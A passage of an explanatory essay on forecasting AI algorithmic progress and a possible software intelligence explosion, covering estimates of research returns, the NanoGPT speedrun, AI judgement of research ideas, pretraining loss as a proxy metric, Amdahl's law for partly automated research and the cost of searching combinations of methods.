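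The main reason is that it is unclear whose work to count. Language models use residual connections, a design feature that owes much to computer vision research, and OpenAI draws on work from universities. Counting only language research or only one company therefore leaves out some of the people who produced the progress, while counting all of computer vision would include many who contributed nothing to it. Ho and Whitfill suspect that the true r is higher than their OpenAI figure, because academic staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than the company's. Including them would lower the growth rate of the input and so raise the estimate of r.

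The output data are also poor. Outside chess, each estimate generally rests on a single average growth rate, so the analyst has to fit the equation to one data point and assume that progress was steady. Any error in that rate directly affects the estimate of r. Tadepalli estimates returns of 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52, and finds that the rate of efficiency progress is the largest source of uncertainty about a software intelligence explosion. In Tadepalli's simulations, an explosion never occurs when efficiency progress is in its slowest fifth, but occurs 85% of the time when it is in its fastest fifth.

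Most estimates of r also measure the wrong kind of efficiency, because they track the compute needed to train a model, while the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the compute needed to use one. More efficient training can produce a smarter model, but it is unclear how much extra research that adds. Tadepalli points out that the usual equation implies enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If a few excellent researchers can achieve more than any number of average ones, gains in ability add more research input than the equation allows, and the estimates are too low. Leaving out post-training also makes them too low, while growth in computing power during the period probably makes them too high.

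Forethought used judgement to try to adjust for all this. Its best guess was 1 to 4 once it included post-training and new abilities, and 0.5 to 2 once it assumed a fixed stock of hardware. The second range is a fair summary of current knowledge, so the evidence does not settle whether AI software is above or below the threshold.

The individual exponents are also a problem. Using λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed at the average of the three estimates after full automation, and nothing else limited progress, AI progress would become ten times faster within about 1.5 years. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, as though researchers never duplicated each other's work and also sped each other up. Ho and Whitfill themselves regard a λ above 1 as unrealistic. With the same r but λ reduced to 1, the tenfold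 acceleration takes almost two years. Also, r cannot stay above 1 indefinitely, because it has to fall as software approaches the physical limits of computation.

### How quickly improvements shrink

Average growth rates give little information about the size of individual improvements. These are much better documented in speedrunning, in which players try to finish a video game as fast as possible. Epoch AI's *Power Laws in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* uses world records from 25 speedrunning categories and finds that successive improvements shrink according to a power law. In a simple hypothetical case, the tenth record would improve the time by a tenth as much as the first, and the hundredth by a hundredth as much. Under a power law, improvements shrink quickly at first and then more slowly, but never reach zero. A model based on this pattern predicted new records clearly better than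 assuming no further improvement did.

The evidence for machine learning is weaker, because even the longest-running benchmarks had only about a dozen record improvements. The power law predicted improvements better than assuming a constant improvement did, but Epoch AI could not show definitively that machine learning follows it. If it does, about one in fifty improvements should be more than ten times the size of recent ones. A forecaster can therefore expect improvements to shrink steadily in most years, but a major advance on the scale of the transformer would not refute the pattern.

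The power law describes gains per record, while r describes gains per unit of research. If more people join and set records more often, progress over time can stay steady even as each record adds less. Relating the power law to r requires knowing how much work went into each record, which neither speedrunners nor most machine learning teams report.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

In a speedrun for language-model training, contributors compete to train a small model to a fixed loss on web text as quickly as possible, using eight Nvidia H100 chips. The starting point was the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31× speedup. Each record includes the exact code change and often a link to the paper or post that inspired it.

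METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, classified every record by how deep the idea was and where it came from. Shallow changes include adjusting a setting or installing a newer version of a library, and moderate ones take some expertise. Together they produced a speedup of about 21×, out of 31× overall. Since speedups multiply, deeper changes contributed only about another 1.5×. One record cut the time by 30%, mainly by switching to FlexAttention, a newly released software tool that was sophisticated but easy to adopt.

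Deep ideas kept appearing. The third record introduced Muon, an optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training) that developers later used in the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Record 58 introduced an attention mechanism with no clear precedent. Record 62 combined an idea from 2017 with a recent one from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

The origin of the ideas changed more than their depth. Contributors took most of the first 20 records from existing research, directly or with changes, and Muon was the only invention among them. A third of the later records were inventions. Over the whole period, imported ideas gave a speedup of 6.7×, adapted ideas 3.0× and invented ideas 1.6×. Contributors used the easy ideas first, starting with published techniques that nobody had yet applied to this task. As they used these up, they had to invent more, usually for smaller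 gains. Frontier AI research has no such stock of ideas, except in other fields, so the 31× speedup reflects catching up more than the pace of discovery. In two analyses that METR cites, which go back to the original GPT-2 of 2019, the FLOP needed for this task fell by only 1.6× to 1.7× a year.

Four of the records credit an AI agent alongside a human. The agents, all specialised research systems, made these changes:

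- Hiverge improved the way the chips share work and the control of connections that skip layers.
- Locus merged several steps of the loss calculation into one.
- Aster improved how the program reads memory.
- Station raised the minimum learning rate and started training on shorter sequences. It also found that the compiled code had been silently ignoring one of the settings, a bug that people had missed for months.

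None of these ideas was deep by METR's classification. However, they look much like those in a random sample of recent human records, so four cases can't show that agents have shallower ideas than people. It is also unclear how much of the direction came from the human partners, how much compute the agents used, or how many attempts failed.

METR gives four cautions about evidence of this kind. First, an agent may have seen the relevant ideas in its training data, so its record may reflect recall more than invention. Second, the history includes only successes, so we can't tell from it how many ideas people or agents tried for each one that worked. Third, a trick that helps a model with 124 million parameters may do nothing for one a thousand times larger. Fourth, pretraining is only one part of AI research, so speeding it up may not speed up the whole. The second caution matters most for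 r, because failed attempts are part of the research input. In a later review of AI contributions to optimization problems, including AI research problems, METR (2026) similarly notes that people are more likely to report successes.

### Proposing ideas and judging them

Even if AI systems can produce unlimited ideas, finding good ones could still limit progress if nobody can tell which are good before testing them. Suppose a laboratory can test 100 ideas a month and one in a hundred works. If it chose which ideas to test at random, ten times as many proposals would still give it one success a month. Better judgment that raised the success rate to one in twenty would give it five. Untested proposals add nothing to a program, which is also why the number of tests was a sensible measure of research input for Stockfish.

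For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Fifteen distinguished coming up with research ideas from carrying them out, and many of them expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate, often citing a lack of creativity or "research taste". Two argued instead that the hard part is validation, because a model can easily generate many ideas but can't easily pick out the good ones.

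One PhD student thought judging ideas might remain hard for models because most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, while models tend to learn what is typical in their training data. Even experts with decades of experience struggle to recognise the exceptional ideas in advance, so there are few reliable judgements for a model to learn from. A professor disagreed and saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work, since a system with enough computing power could search through design choices and keep those that improved performance. The two were partly describing different work, because this kind of search suits improvements that show up quickly in a score, including most of the speedrun's records, but helps much less with an idea whose value appears only after a year of further development.

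The interviews record the opinions of a small, self-selected sample, the 25 researchers who accepted out of 182 invited. They also took place a year before the strongest current evidence. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems can now sometimes predict better than human experts which research ideas will succeed, citing *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), and can sometimes choose better next steps. This weakens the claim that AI systems can't judge ideas, but it doesn't show whether they can judge the unusual ideas that the PhD student had in mind.

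Some evidence also comes from AI-generated ideas that were carried through to finished results. In one project that Chan's team describes, an automated system generated ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine learning conference. Workshops can have laxer standards than the main conference, and passing review is a long way from improving a frontier model. In another project, AI systems working alone produced better solutions to an AI safety research problem than human experts did. The problem was already chosen for them, however, so the result shows skill at finding solutions more than at choosing what to work on.

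AI systems are quickly automating the work of carrying out research. Chan's team cites Anthropic figures showing that the share of the company's research and development that AI systems finish by themselves, with only broad human oversight, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August. If the systems' judgement improves more slowly than their ability to carry out research, people will spend more of their time choosing among ideas, and research will speed up by less than the share of automated work suggests. According to METR (2026), the most uncertain relationship in models of self-improving AI is how strongly better AI speeds up algorithmic progress. A rough calculation in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that this feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration without more human labour or chips, but is getting stronger.

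### What this changes in a forecast

A forecaster can represent scarcer ideas by lowering r, or by keeping r fixed and calculating how fast research input must grow to sustain the trend. For a trend of 3× a year, research input must grow by a factor of 3^(1/r) each year, which is 3× if r is 1 and about 1.7× if r is 2. The OpenAI figures imply that the company's research input has been growing roughly 3× a year, which is about what the trend requires if r is close to 1 and well above what it requires if r is 2.

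Suppose budgets tighten and research input grows only 1.5× a year from now on. If λ is 1, efficiency after three years would be about 7× with r at 1 and about 18× with r at 2, compared with 27× if the old trend continued. In the long run, efficiency would grow 1.5× a year with r at 1 and 2.25× with r at 2. AI systems could make up some of the missing growth, in which case the forecaster should add their work to research input and leave r unchanged, because raising both would count the same gain twice.

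## Research goals that are hard to specify

More research input helps only if researchers can tell whether a change has made a model better. When a program can score each attempt, they can quickly identify and keep what works, and AI systems can run much of the search themselves. If the goal is a promising research direction or a model with better judgement, people first have to agree on what counts as success, then assess each result by hand or wait months for evidence. They test fewer ideas, keep some changes that don't help and discard some that would have. Slower and less reliable testing means a lower θ in the idea-production equation. β would also be higher if researchers used up the easily scored improvements first and had mostly vague goals left.

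Goals that are hard to specify also slow the training of AI systems to do research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, describes large gains from reinforcement learning in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Developers find reinforcement learning harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing what to research next.

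### How the choice of measure changes the picture

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, collected records of improvement in areas such as chess, factoring large numbers and machine learning. She warned that progress on well-defined measures will tend to overstate the progress people care about, and that warning still applies. Qualities that are easy to measure may improve faster than vaguer ones, especially when developers use the measure to guide their work. In voice recognition, for instance, accuracy under fixed conditions is much easier to measure than the number of real situations the software can cope with, weighted by how often people would want to use it in them.

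Progress is also overstated because people like to report on problems where it turned out to be fast. Grace found that programs for solving logic puzzles improved by 5–15% a year in regular competitions, but significantly faster in surveys whose authors picked the problems afterwards. She therefore trusts measures chosen in advance.

As with transistor counts, whether progress seems to be speeding up or slowing down also depends on the measure. Grace gives the example of a chess program that gets faster. The number of positions it examines grows in proportion to its speed, while its Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, rises by a roughly constant amount with each doubling of speed. Suppose that speed doubles every year and each doubling adds 100 Elo points. The yearly gain in positions examined then doubles each year, while the yearly gain in Elo stays the same. Progress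 seems to slow down if it is measured by the program's expected score against an opponent that started out equal and never improves, which rises from 50% to 64%, 76%, 85% and 91% over four years.

Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, show the same effect in language models. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, GPT-4o 88.7% in 2024 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. Faulty questions make it hard to get much above 93%. The distance to 93% shrank by about 35% each year, from 6.6 points to 4.3 and then 2.8, even though the yearly gain fell from 2.3 points to 1.5. Gains in points can therefore understate progress when scores are close to the practical maximum, which partly offsets the bias that Grace describes.

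Measuring difficulty in human working time doesn't remove the problem. METR's "time horizon" is the time people need for software tasks that an AI system has a 50% chance of completing. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A period of fast growth in the time horizon could come from this uneven difficulty as much as from better methods.

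Grace advises anyone studying self-improvement to measure output in the same units as input, which for AI means the amount of research the improved systems can do. No benchmark measures this directly, so forecasters have to use a proxy.

### Pretraining loss as a stand-in

When researchers can't measure their target, they choose a proxy and work on improving that. The two improve together until someone finds a way to improve one without the other, which makes the proxy a less reliable guide to the target. Pretraining loss is a public example of this pattern.

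When the goal is a more capable model, loss is an attractive stand-in because any unseen text can serve as the test, a computer can grade it, and small improvements are visible before a model passes some threshold. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in the November 2026 essay that most of the techniques developers add to a model only harness intelligence that comes from training it to predict a very large body of text. If so, progress in prediction should be the best single guide to progress in AI. Pachocki wants developers to adopt loss as a shared metric that can inform safety standards.

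Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that loss has held up well as a measure while many benchmarks became obsolete, and that improvements in loss came with advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's test data, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. But researchers can't use loss to tell in advance which abilities will arrive at which value. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted this.

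Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December 2026 that loss is an excellent research tool, because developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but that it has three drawbacks as a limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists them: loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning, developers can shift the number by changing the training set-up or evaluation format, and a cap on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

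The evidence for the missing gains comes from OpenAI's own models. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's comparison of their losses with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
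| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, loss fell by only 0.002, but the index rose 22 points. GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4o's loss by 14 times as much but scored only 10 points higher. Anyone choosing the best of the four models by loss would choose GPT-4.5, although o3 is clearly more capable on the index. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal losses but score 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do, but no upper bound.

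This is good evidence that loss misses a large source of progress, but weaker evidence about how much it misses. The capability index is also a proxy, built from benchmarks, and many of those reward the checkable skills that reinforcement learning improves most. Kaplan's comparison shows that the two proxies diverge, but deciding which is more accurate takes judgement because nobody has directly observed what they are meant to measure. Pachocki's proposal allows for some of this, since it would base limits on loss together with other measurements.

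The clearest example of how loss can shift without a change in ability is a change of tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens. Developers often report loss as an average per token. Suppose an old tokenizer cuts a passage into 250 tokens and a model's average loss is 0.90, for a total of 225. A new tokenizer cuts the same passage into 200 longer tokens, and a new model has the same total loss. Its average is about 1.13, which looks much worse, although the two models predict the passage equally well. Dividing the total by the number of characters would fix this case. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI's figures may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Different training data can also change the loss without changing general ability. Anthropic and OpenAI each measure loss on their own data, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable.

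Kaplan worries that developers could use reinforcement learning to get around a cap on loss. They could pretrain a smaller model and then apply more reinforcement learning to it, so that capability kept rising while loss stayed within the limit. Economists call this Goodhart's law: a measure becomes less reliable when people make it a target.

The rate of algorithmic progress can differ between stages of training. Pretraining researchers can compare many changes quickly because loss predicts a model's initial strength fairly well. Researchers working on later training have to combine benchmarks with human opinion, and a change that helps one ability may harm another. A forecaster who uses loss alone would also misread the recent past. Loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, even though the abilities of OpenAI's models improved over that period. Cotra and Denain (2026) estimate in *Interpreting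 a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss then fell about seven times faster from early 2026.

### Which research tasks AI agents complete

If vague goals are a real obstacle, AI agents should do better at research tasks with a clear test of success. The most detailed figures from inside a developer are in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which the company published in November 2026. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports these estimates of how often agents finished a task without human help:

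| Task | Period | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Work that would take a person 2–4 hours | March 2026 | 23% |
| Work that would take a person 2–4 hours | October 2026 | 46% |
| Work that would take a person 4–8 hours | March 2026 | 13% |
| Work that would take a person 4–8 hours | October 2026 | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | August to mid-October 2026 | 79% |
| Writing code that runs and serves models | August to mid-October 2026 | 25% |

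The EconoTimes report doesn't explain the gap between 79% and 25%, and how easily someone can check the result would be a poor guess at the reason. Code for serving models has the lower rate even though it is fairly easy to test, since engineers can measure whether it runs, how fast it is and whether its output is correct. The tasks probably also differ in length, in how much of a large system the agent has to understand, and in how high a standard the result must meet. A clear test of success may be necessary for rapid automation, but it doesn't seem to be enough, given these figures.

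OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents, so the increase in the success rate since March could partly reflect better choices of task.

METR's own tests give better evidence that judgement is harder for AI. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's new results on the skills that matter for AI research. In one test, AI models designed new evaluations of AI systems and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that the researchers considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, while their abilities on checkable tasks kept growing exponentially. Two tests are a small sample of what judgement involves, and METR's staff may have particular tastes in evaluations. Even so, designing an evaluation is very close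 to the problem of this section, because it means working out how to measure something that nobody can yet measure well.

### The arithmetic of partly automated research

Suppose AI speeds up the tasks with clear goals and leaves the rest alone. Let f be the share of working time that the sped-up tasks used to take, and s the factor by which AI speeds them up. A project that took one unit of time now takes 1 − f for the unchanged part and f/s for the rest, so:

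total speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Amdahl's law gives the overall speedup when only part of a task gets faster. If 80% of the work in a 100-day project is done 10 times faster, that work takes 8 days and the unchanged work still takes 20. The project then takes 28 days, a speedup of about 3.6×. The speedup can never exceed 5×, because the 20 days remain however fast the other work becomes.

| Share of work sped up (f) | Total speedup, s = 10 | Total speedup, s = 100 | Limit |
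|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 0.80 | 3.6× | 4.8× | 5× |
| 0.95 | 6.9× | 17× | 20× |
| 0.99 | 9.2× | 50× | 100× |

If AI does 80% of the work (f = 0.8), making it ten times faster again adds little to the overall speedup, while extending it to another 15% of the work raises the limit on that speedup fourfold. The tasks with the vaguest goals may take up only a small share of researchers' time today, but once AI did the rest, they would largely determine the pace of research.

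In a survey in OpenAI's report, the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep frontier coding agents. If 60 people with agents are worth 100 without them, agents multiply the value of each person's work by about 1.7. In the formula, that speedup requires f to be at least 0.4, even if agents do their share of the work instantly. This is only a rough check, because it relies on opinions about a hypothetical trade from people who like the tools. It also covers only the work of staff, which is not the only input to research.

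The formula rests on several assumptions. The mix of work stays the same, every project needs all of it, and people don't do their part while the AI does its own. It also leaves out the time people spend explaining tasks and checking results, which is where poorly specified goals do further damage. Suppose a task would take a person T hours, an agent succeeds with probability p, and checking its work takes c hours. If a failed attempt is useless and the person then does the task, the expected human time is:

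c + (1 − p) · T

Delegating a task saves time only if the time spent checking the result, c, is less than p · T, the agent's success rate multiplied by the time the researcher would take to do the task. For a three-hour task at OpenAI's October success rate of 46%, half an hour of checking brings the expected time down to 2.1 hours, a speedup of 1.4×. At the March rate of 23%, the speedup would have been only 1.07×. But if checking takes an hour and a half, the expected time at the October rate is 3.1 hours, slightly longer than doing the task without the agent. An agent with the same success rate can therefore speed up well-specified work but slow down vague work, which takes longer to check. The calculation also overstates the benefit of delegating vague work, because it assumes that the researcher notices every failure.

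### Reorganising work around what is easy to check

The usual reply to Amdahl's law is that the mix of work will change as people do more of the tasks that have become faster. A writer on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, similarly argues that once engineers' work speeds up, they will do more of other kinds of work to take advantage of the speedup. Researchers who used to think hard about which of ten designs to try could instead have agents build and test all ten. They could also break a vague goal into smaller ones that a program can score. OpenAI's caution about changing assignments suggests that some of this may already be happening.

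How much speeding up checkable work helps research depends on how well that work can replace judgement. Suppose research output is X^0.8 · Y^0.2, where X is the amount of checkable work and Y is the amount of judgement. In this Cobb–Douglas function, more of one input can always make up for a shortage of the other, though less and less efficiently. If AI does the checkable work ten times as fast and people divide their time as before, X rises tenfold, Y stays the same, and output rises 10^0.8, or 6.3×. A hundredfold speedup raises output about 40×. Amdahl's law gives 3.6× and 4.8× for these speedups, because it treats the two kinds of work as perfect complements.

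The truth probably lies between these and varies by task. Testing all ten designs is a good substitute for choosing well when each test is quick and needs little compute, but a poor one when each test needs a large training run. No source here has measured the rate of substitution for AI research, so a forecast that depends on it is largely a guess.

Reorganising research around checkable work also has a cost that the reply tends to omit. Checkable tasks are only proxies for the researchers' actual goals, so measured progress speeds up more than progress towards those goals, as Grace warned. The more successfully a laboratory reorganises around scores, the less useful those scores become as a measure of its overall progress.

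### Discounts and lags in forecasts

Forecasters can allow for this by discounting rates of progress measured on benchmarks. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of transformative AI, for example, assumed slower algorithmic progress than image-recognition benchmarks had shown. The discount works best when applied to the number of doublings. Suppose efficiency on benchmarks grows 10× a year, which is about 3.3 doublings, and the forecaster thinks 70% of those doublings carry over to the abilities that matter. The discounted rate is 10^0.7, or about 5× a year. Over five years, that compounds to about 3,200× instead of 100,000×.

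The discount also lowers r, the returns to research, in the same proportion. Multiplying an r of 1.4 by 70% gives about 1, which would turn an accelerating forecast into a steady one. The 70% is only an illustration, and published estimates don't include a well-tested figure to replace it. Forecasters should also check what the original rate measured, because a rate based on pretraining loss already leaves out most gains from later training, and a further discount could make it too low.

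Recent experience is a reason not to discount benchmark trends heavily by default. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the best time horizon on METR's software tasks would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, while the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20. By early March that forecast already looked much too conservative, as Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, up from about five for a model released two and a half months earlier. The new estimate was very uncertain (95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours) because METR had few tasks that long. The miss was on the benchmark itself, so it doesn't show that real research sped up as much, but discounting a trend that is already too low can make a forecast's error larger.

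The other adjustment is to add a lag between automating most research tasks and automating the last ones. Suppose AI does its share of the work 100 times as fast as people, and that share reaches 80%, then 95% two years later and 99% two years after that. By Amdahl's law, research speeds up 4.8×, then 17×, then 50×. A forecaster who treated 80% as full automation would expect a 100× speedup four years before research reached 50×. Tom Davidson's model of AI takeoff includes this kind of lag, as a gap in effective compute between AI that can do a modest share of tasks and AI that can do them all.

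A lag delays a software intelligence explosion without changing r, so it affects the date more than the eventual outcome. If AI never acquired some kinds of judgement, and checkable work couldn't replace them, the lag would become a lasting cap on how much AI could speed up research. METR's results support a lag more than a permanent cap, because they describe what models could do in November 2026, and the skills METR can measure were improving quickly. The lag exists because nobody has a good way to score the tasks AI would have to master to end it, which also makes its length hard to estimate.

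## The cost of searching through combinations of methods

Many methods that could improve a model are already public, but developers can take months to turn them into a better training recipe, partly because the methods interact. A change that saves 20% of the compute in one recipe may save nothing in another, so researchers have to test changes together as well as one at a time.

Interactions between methods can remove a large part of the expected gain. In experiments on small language models, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* measured several changes separately, including a better optimizer and the switch from LSTMs to transformers. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a total of 21.7× (4.4 doublings), but the model with all the changes was only 7.9× as efficient as the LSTM (3.0 doublings). A likely reason is that the benefits overlap. If two changes both make training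 more stable, the second one added has less instability left to reduce.

Interactions can also hide a gain. A new optimizer often needs a different learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model's parameters, and it can look worse than the old optimizer until someone retunes that setting. In the experiment described in Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), AI agents often tested new optimizers without retuning the learning rate first, and so dropped promising ideas too early. One was probably the optimizer SOAP, which the agents gave up on in the first round but used in their best recipes in the last round.

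Testing every combination of changes quickly becomes impractical as the number of changes grows. Suppose a team has 20 possible changes and can either make or skip each one. Testing each change alone takes 20 trials, and testing every pair takes 20 × 19 / 2 = 190. Testing every combination takes 2^20, or about a million. At five minutes a trial, a million trials would take one chip about ten years. A thousand chips could finish in less than four days, but with ten more changes they would also take about ten years.

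Researchers usually find the best single change, test the other 19 on top of it, keep the best of those, and continue, rather than testing every combination. This takes at most 20 + 19 + … + 1 = 210 trials and works well if the changes hardly interact, but it misses any pair of changes that help only when used together. The number of trials a good search needs therefore depends on how common such pairs are, which the 7.9× result doesn't measure.

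### Why luck runs out

Trying things at random also has steeply diminishing returns. Suppose the value of each trial is an independent draw from an exponential distribution with mean 1, so that most trials are worth little and a few are worth a lot. The expected value of the best of K trials is:

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K ≈ ln K + 0.58

| Trials | Expected best | Chance that the next trial beats the best so far | Efficiency gain if each unit of value is a doubling |
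|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 | about 1 in 10 | 7.6× |
| 100 | 5.2 | about 1 in 100 | 36× |
| 1,000 | 7.5 | about 1 in 1,000 | 180× |

After K independent trials, the next one is as likely as any other to be the best, so its chance of beating them all and setting a record is about 1/K. Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, proves that this holds for almost any continuous distribution. The shape of the distribution determines only how much each record improves on the last. Because the chance falls as trials accumulate, it takes ten times as many trials, on average, to set about 2.3 more records as it took to set the previous 2.3.

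That shape also determines r, the returns to research. If each unit of value is a doubling of efficiency, as in the last column, every tenfold increase in trials multiplies efficiency by nearly five, and r stays at about 0.7. If each unit is instead a fixed amount of efficiency, going from 10 to 100 trials multiplies efficiency by 1.8, and r is about 0.25. Going from 100 to 1,000 multiplies it by only 1.4, r is about 0.16, and r keeps falling with more trials. The two cases differ in how common very large percentage gains are, which is hard to judge from a few dozen past improvements.

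### Recombination and steady growth

If the chance of finding a better combination falls this fast, it is puzzling that technology has kept improving at a fairly steady rate. One explanation from economists is that the number of possible combinations grows quickly enough to compensate.

Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, models new ideas as combinations of old ones, much as plant breeders cross existing varieties. Each successful combination can then be combined with others. The essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* gives an example with 100 initial ideas, which can form 4,950 pairs. If 1% of the pairs are useful, they add 49 ideas. These make 6,076 new pairs possible, which add about 61 more ideas. A few rounds later, there are 153 million pairs to test. If each test cost $1 million, the entire output of the US economy in 2020 would have paid for only 21 million tests.

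From that point on, progress depends on the resources available for testing, because there are always more pairs than anyone can try. Weitzman concludes that growth is ultimately limited by the ability to turn potential ideas into usable ones. In this model, growth stays steady only if a constant share of combinations remains useful, which isn't guaranteed.

Jones drops this assumption and lets combinations vary in quality, with very good ones extremely rare. N parts that can each be included or left out give 2^N combinations. With the exponential distribution above, the expected quality of the best combination is about ln(2^N), or 0.69 × N, which is about 14 with 20 parts and 28 with 40. If the number of parts grows by a steady percentage each year, the best combination improves by the same percentage. With a normal distribution, which has a thinner tail, it improves steadily at half that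 rate.

The weak point of Jones's model is how it treats the cost of testing. Going from 20 parts to 40 raises the number of combinations from about a million to a trillion, and the model assumes researchers learn the value of every combination. The essay interprets this as sorting through the possibilities for free and then paying to develop only the promising ones. If every trial costs something and budgets grow by a steady percentage, the number of trials grows by a steady percentage too. The expected value of the best combination found then rises by a constant amount each year, so its percentage growth rate falls. Steady percentage growth would require the distribution of values to have a thicker tail, like the one in the table's last column.

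Jones cites as evidence a substantial rise in the yearly numbers of patents, breakthrough patents and academic publications. The model predicts this rise because each new record from a thin-tailed distribution is only a small improvement on the last, so steady growth needs more and more records. But these data cover the whole economy and don't show how easily researchers can rule out bad combinations.

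Experienced machine learning researchers can reject most combinations of methods without a trial, though their judgement is scarce. Two recipes that share most of their parts usually perform similarly, so a search can start from the best recipe so far. Faster chips can't replace this kind of selection, because 266 yes-or-no choices allow about as many combinations as there are atoms in the observable universe.

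### Making trials cheaper

The most common way to save compute is to test changes on small models. If each trial uses a thousandth of the compute, researchers can run a thousand times as many. They train models of several small sizes with and without a change, fit a scaling law to each set of results, and compare the two curves at the size they plan to build. This can fail because some changes help small models but not large ones, or the reverse.

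Developers can also use small models to choose hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate. The best learning rate usually changes as a model gets wider, so copying it from a small model to a large one can waste much of a training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tuned the learning rate at several sizes and fitted a smooth curve through the results. Maximal update parametrization (µP) instead adjusts each layer's starting values and learning rate according to the model's width, so that the best setting for a narrow model stays close to the best for a wide one. Trying 50 settings, each with a thousandth of the compute of a full run, then takes 5% of one full run's compute instead of 50 full runs. Settings transfer most reliably across widths. Longer training, larger batches or a new architecture can shift the best values, and developers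 may have to tune again.

Early stopping saves compute by ending weak trials before they finish. Suppose a team has 64 candidates and a full trial takes 64 hours. It runs all 64 for one hour, continues the best 16 to four hours, continues the best four to 16 hours, and finishes only the best one. This takes 208 hours instead of 4,096, or about one-twentieth of the compute. But the early ranking can be wrong. The loss usually drops quickly near the end of training, as the learning rate falls, and a candidate that looks poor halfway through may gain the most from this drop. In the Prime Intellect experiment, the agent Codex sometimes stopped runs before this period had finished.

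Testing in stages applies the same idea to the tests. A candidate has to pass a test that uses little compute before it gets one that uses more, so broken or clearly bad code wastes little compute. However, a useful change that fails the early test never reaches the later test on which it would have done well.

These shortcuts allow more trials, which makes lucky results more common. If 1,000 useless changes produce scores that vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.1%, the best will look about 0.3% better than the baseline. Rerunning the apparent winners with different random starting values removes most of these false gains, but uses some of the compute that the shortcuts saved.

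### From architecture search to research agents

In neural architecture search, a method older than today's AI agents, a program chooses a network's design from a menu that people wrote. If a network has 12 layers and each can be one of six types, there are about two billion possible designs. The program trains some of them, scores them, and uses the scores to choose which to try next. It can find a better arrangement of known layers, but it can't add a type of layer that isn't on the menu.

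Language models removed this restriction, because they can propose changes to the code itself. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a system at Google DeepMind that works in a loop:

1. The system picks a program from its database, along with other earlier programs as inspiration.
2. A language model proposes a change to the code.
3. A scoring program that people supplied runs the new version, starting with the easier tests.
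4. The system stores the result in the database, where good programs become starting points for later changes.

A search needs fewer trials when its proposals are better. AlphaEvolve needs thousands of proposals, while its predecessor, FunSearch, needed millions. AlphaEvolve can therefore spend around 100 hours of computing on each proposal, which would be impractical with a million.

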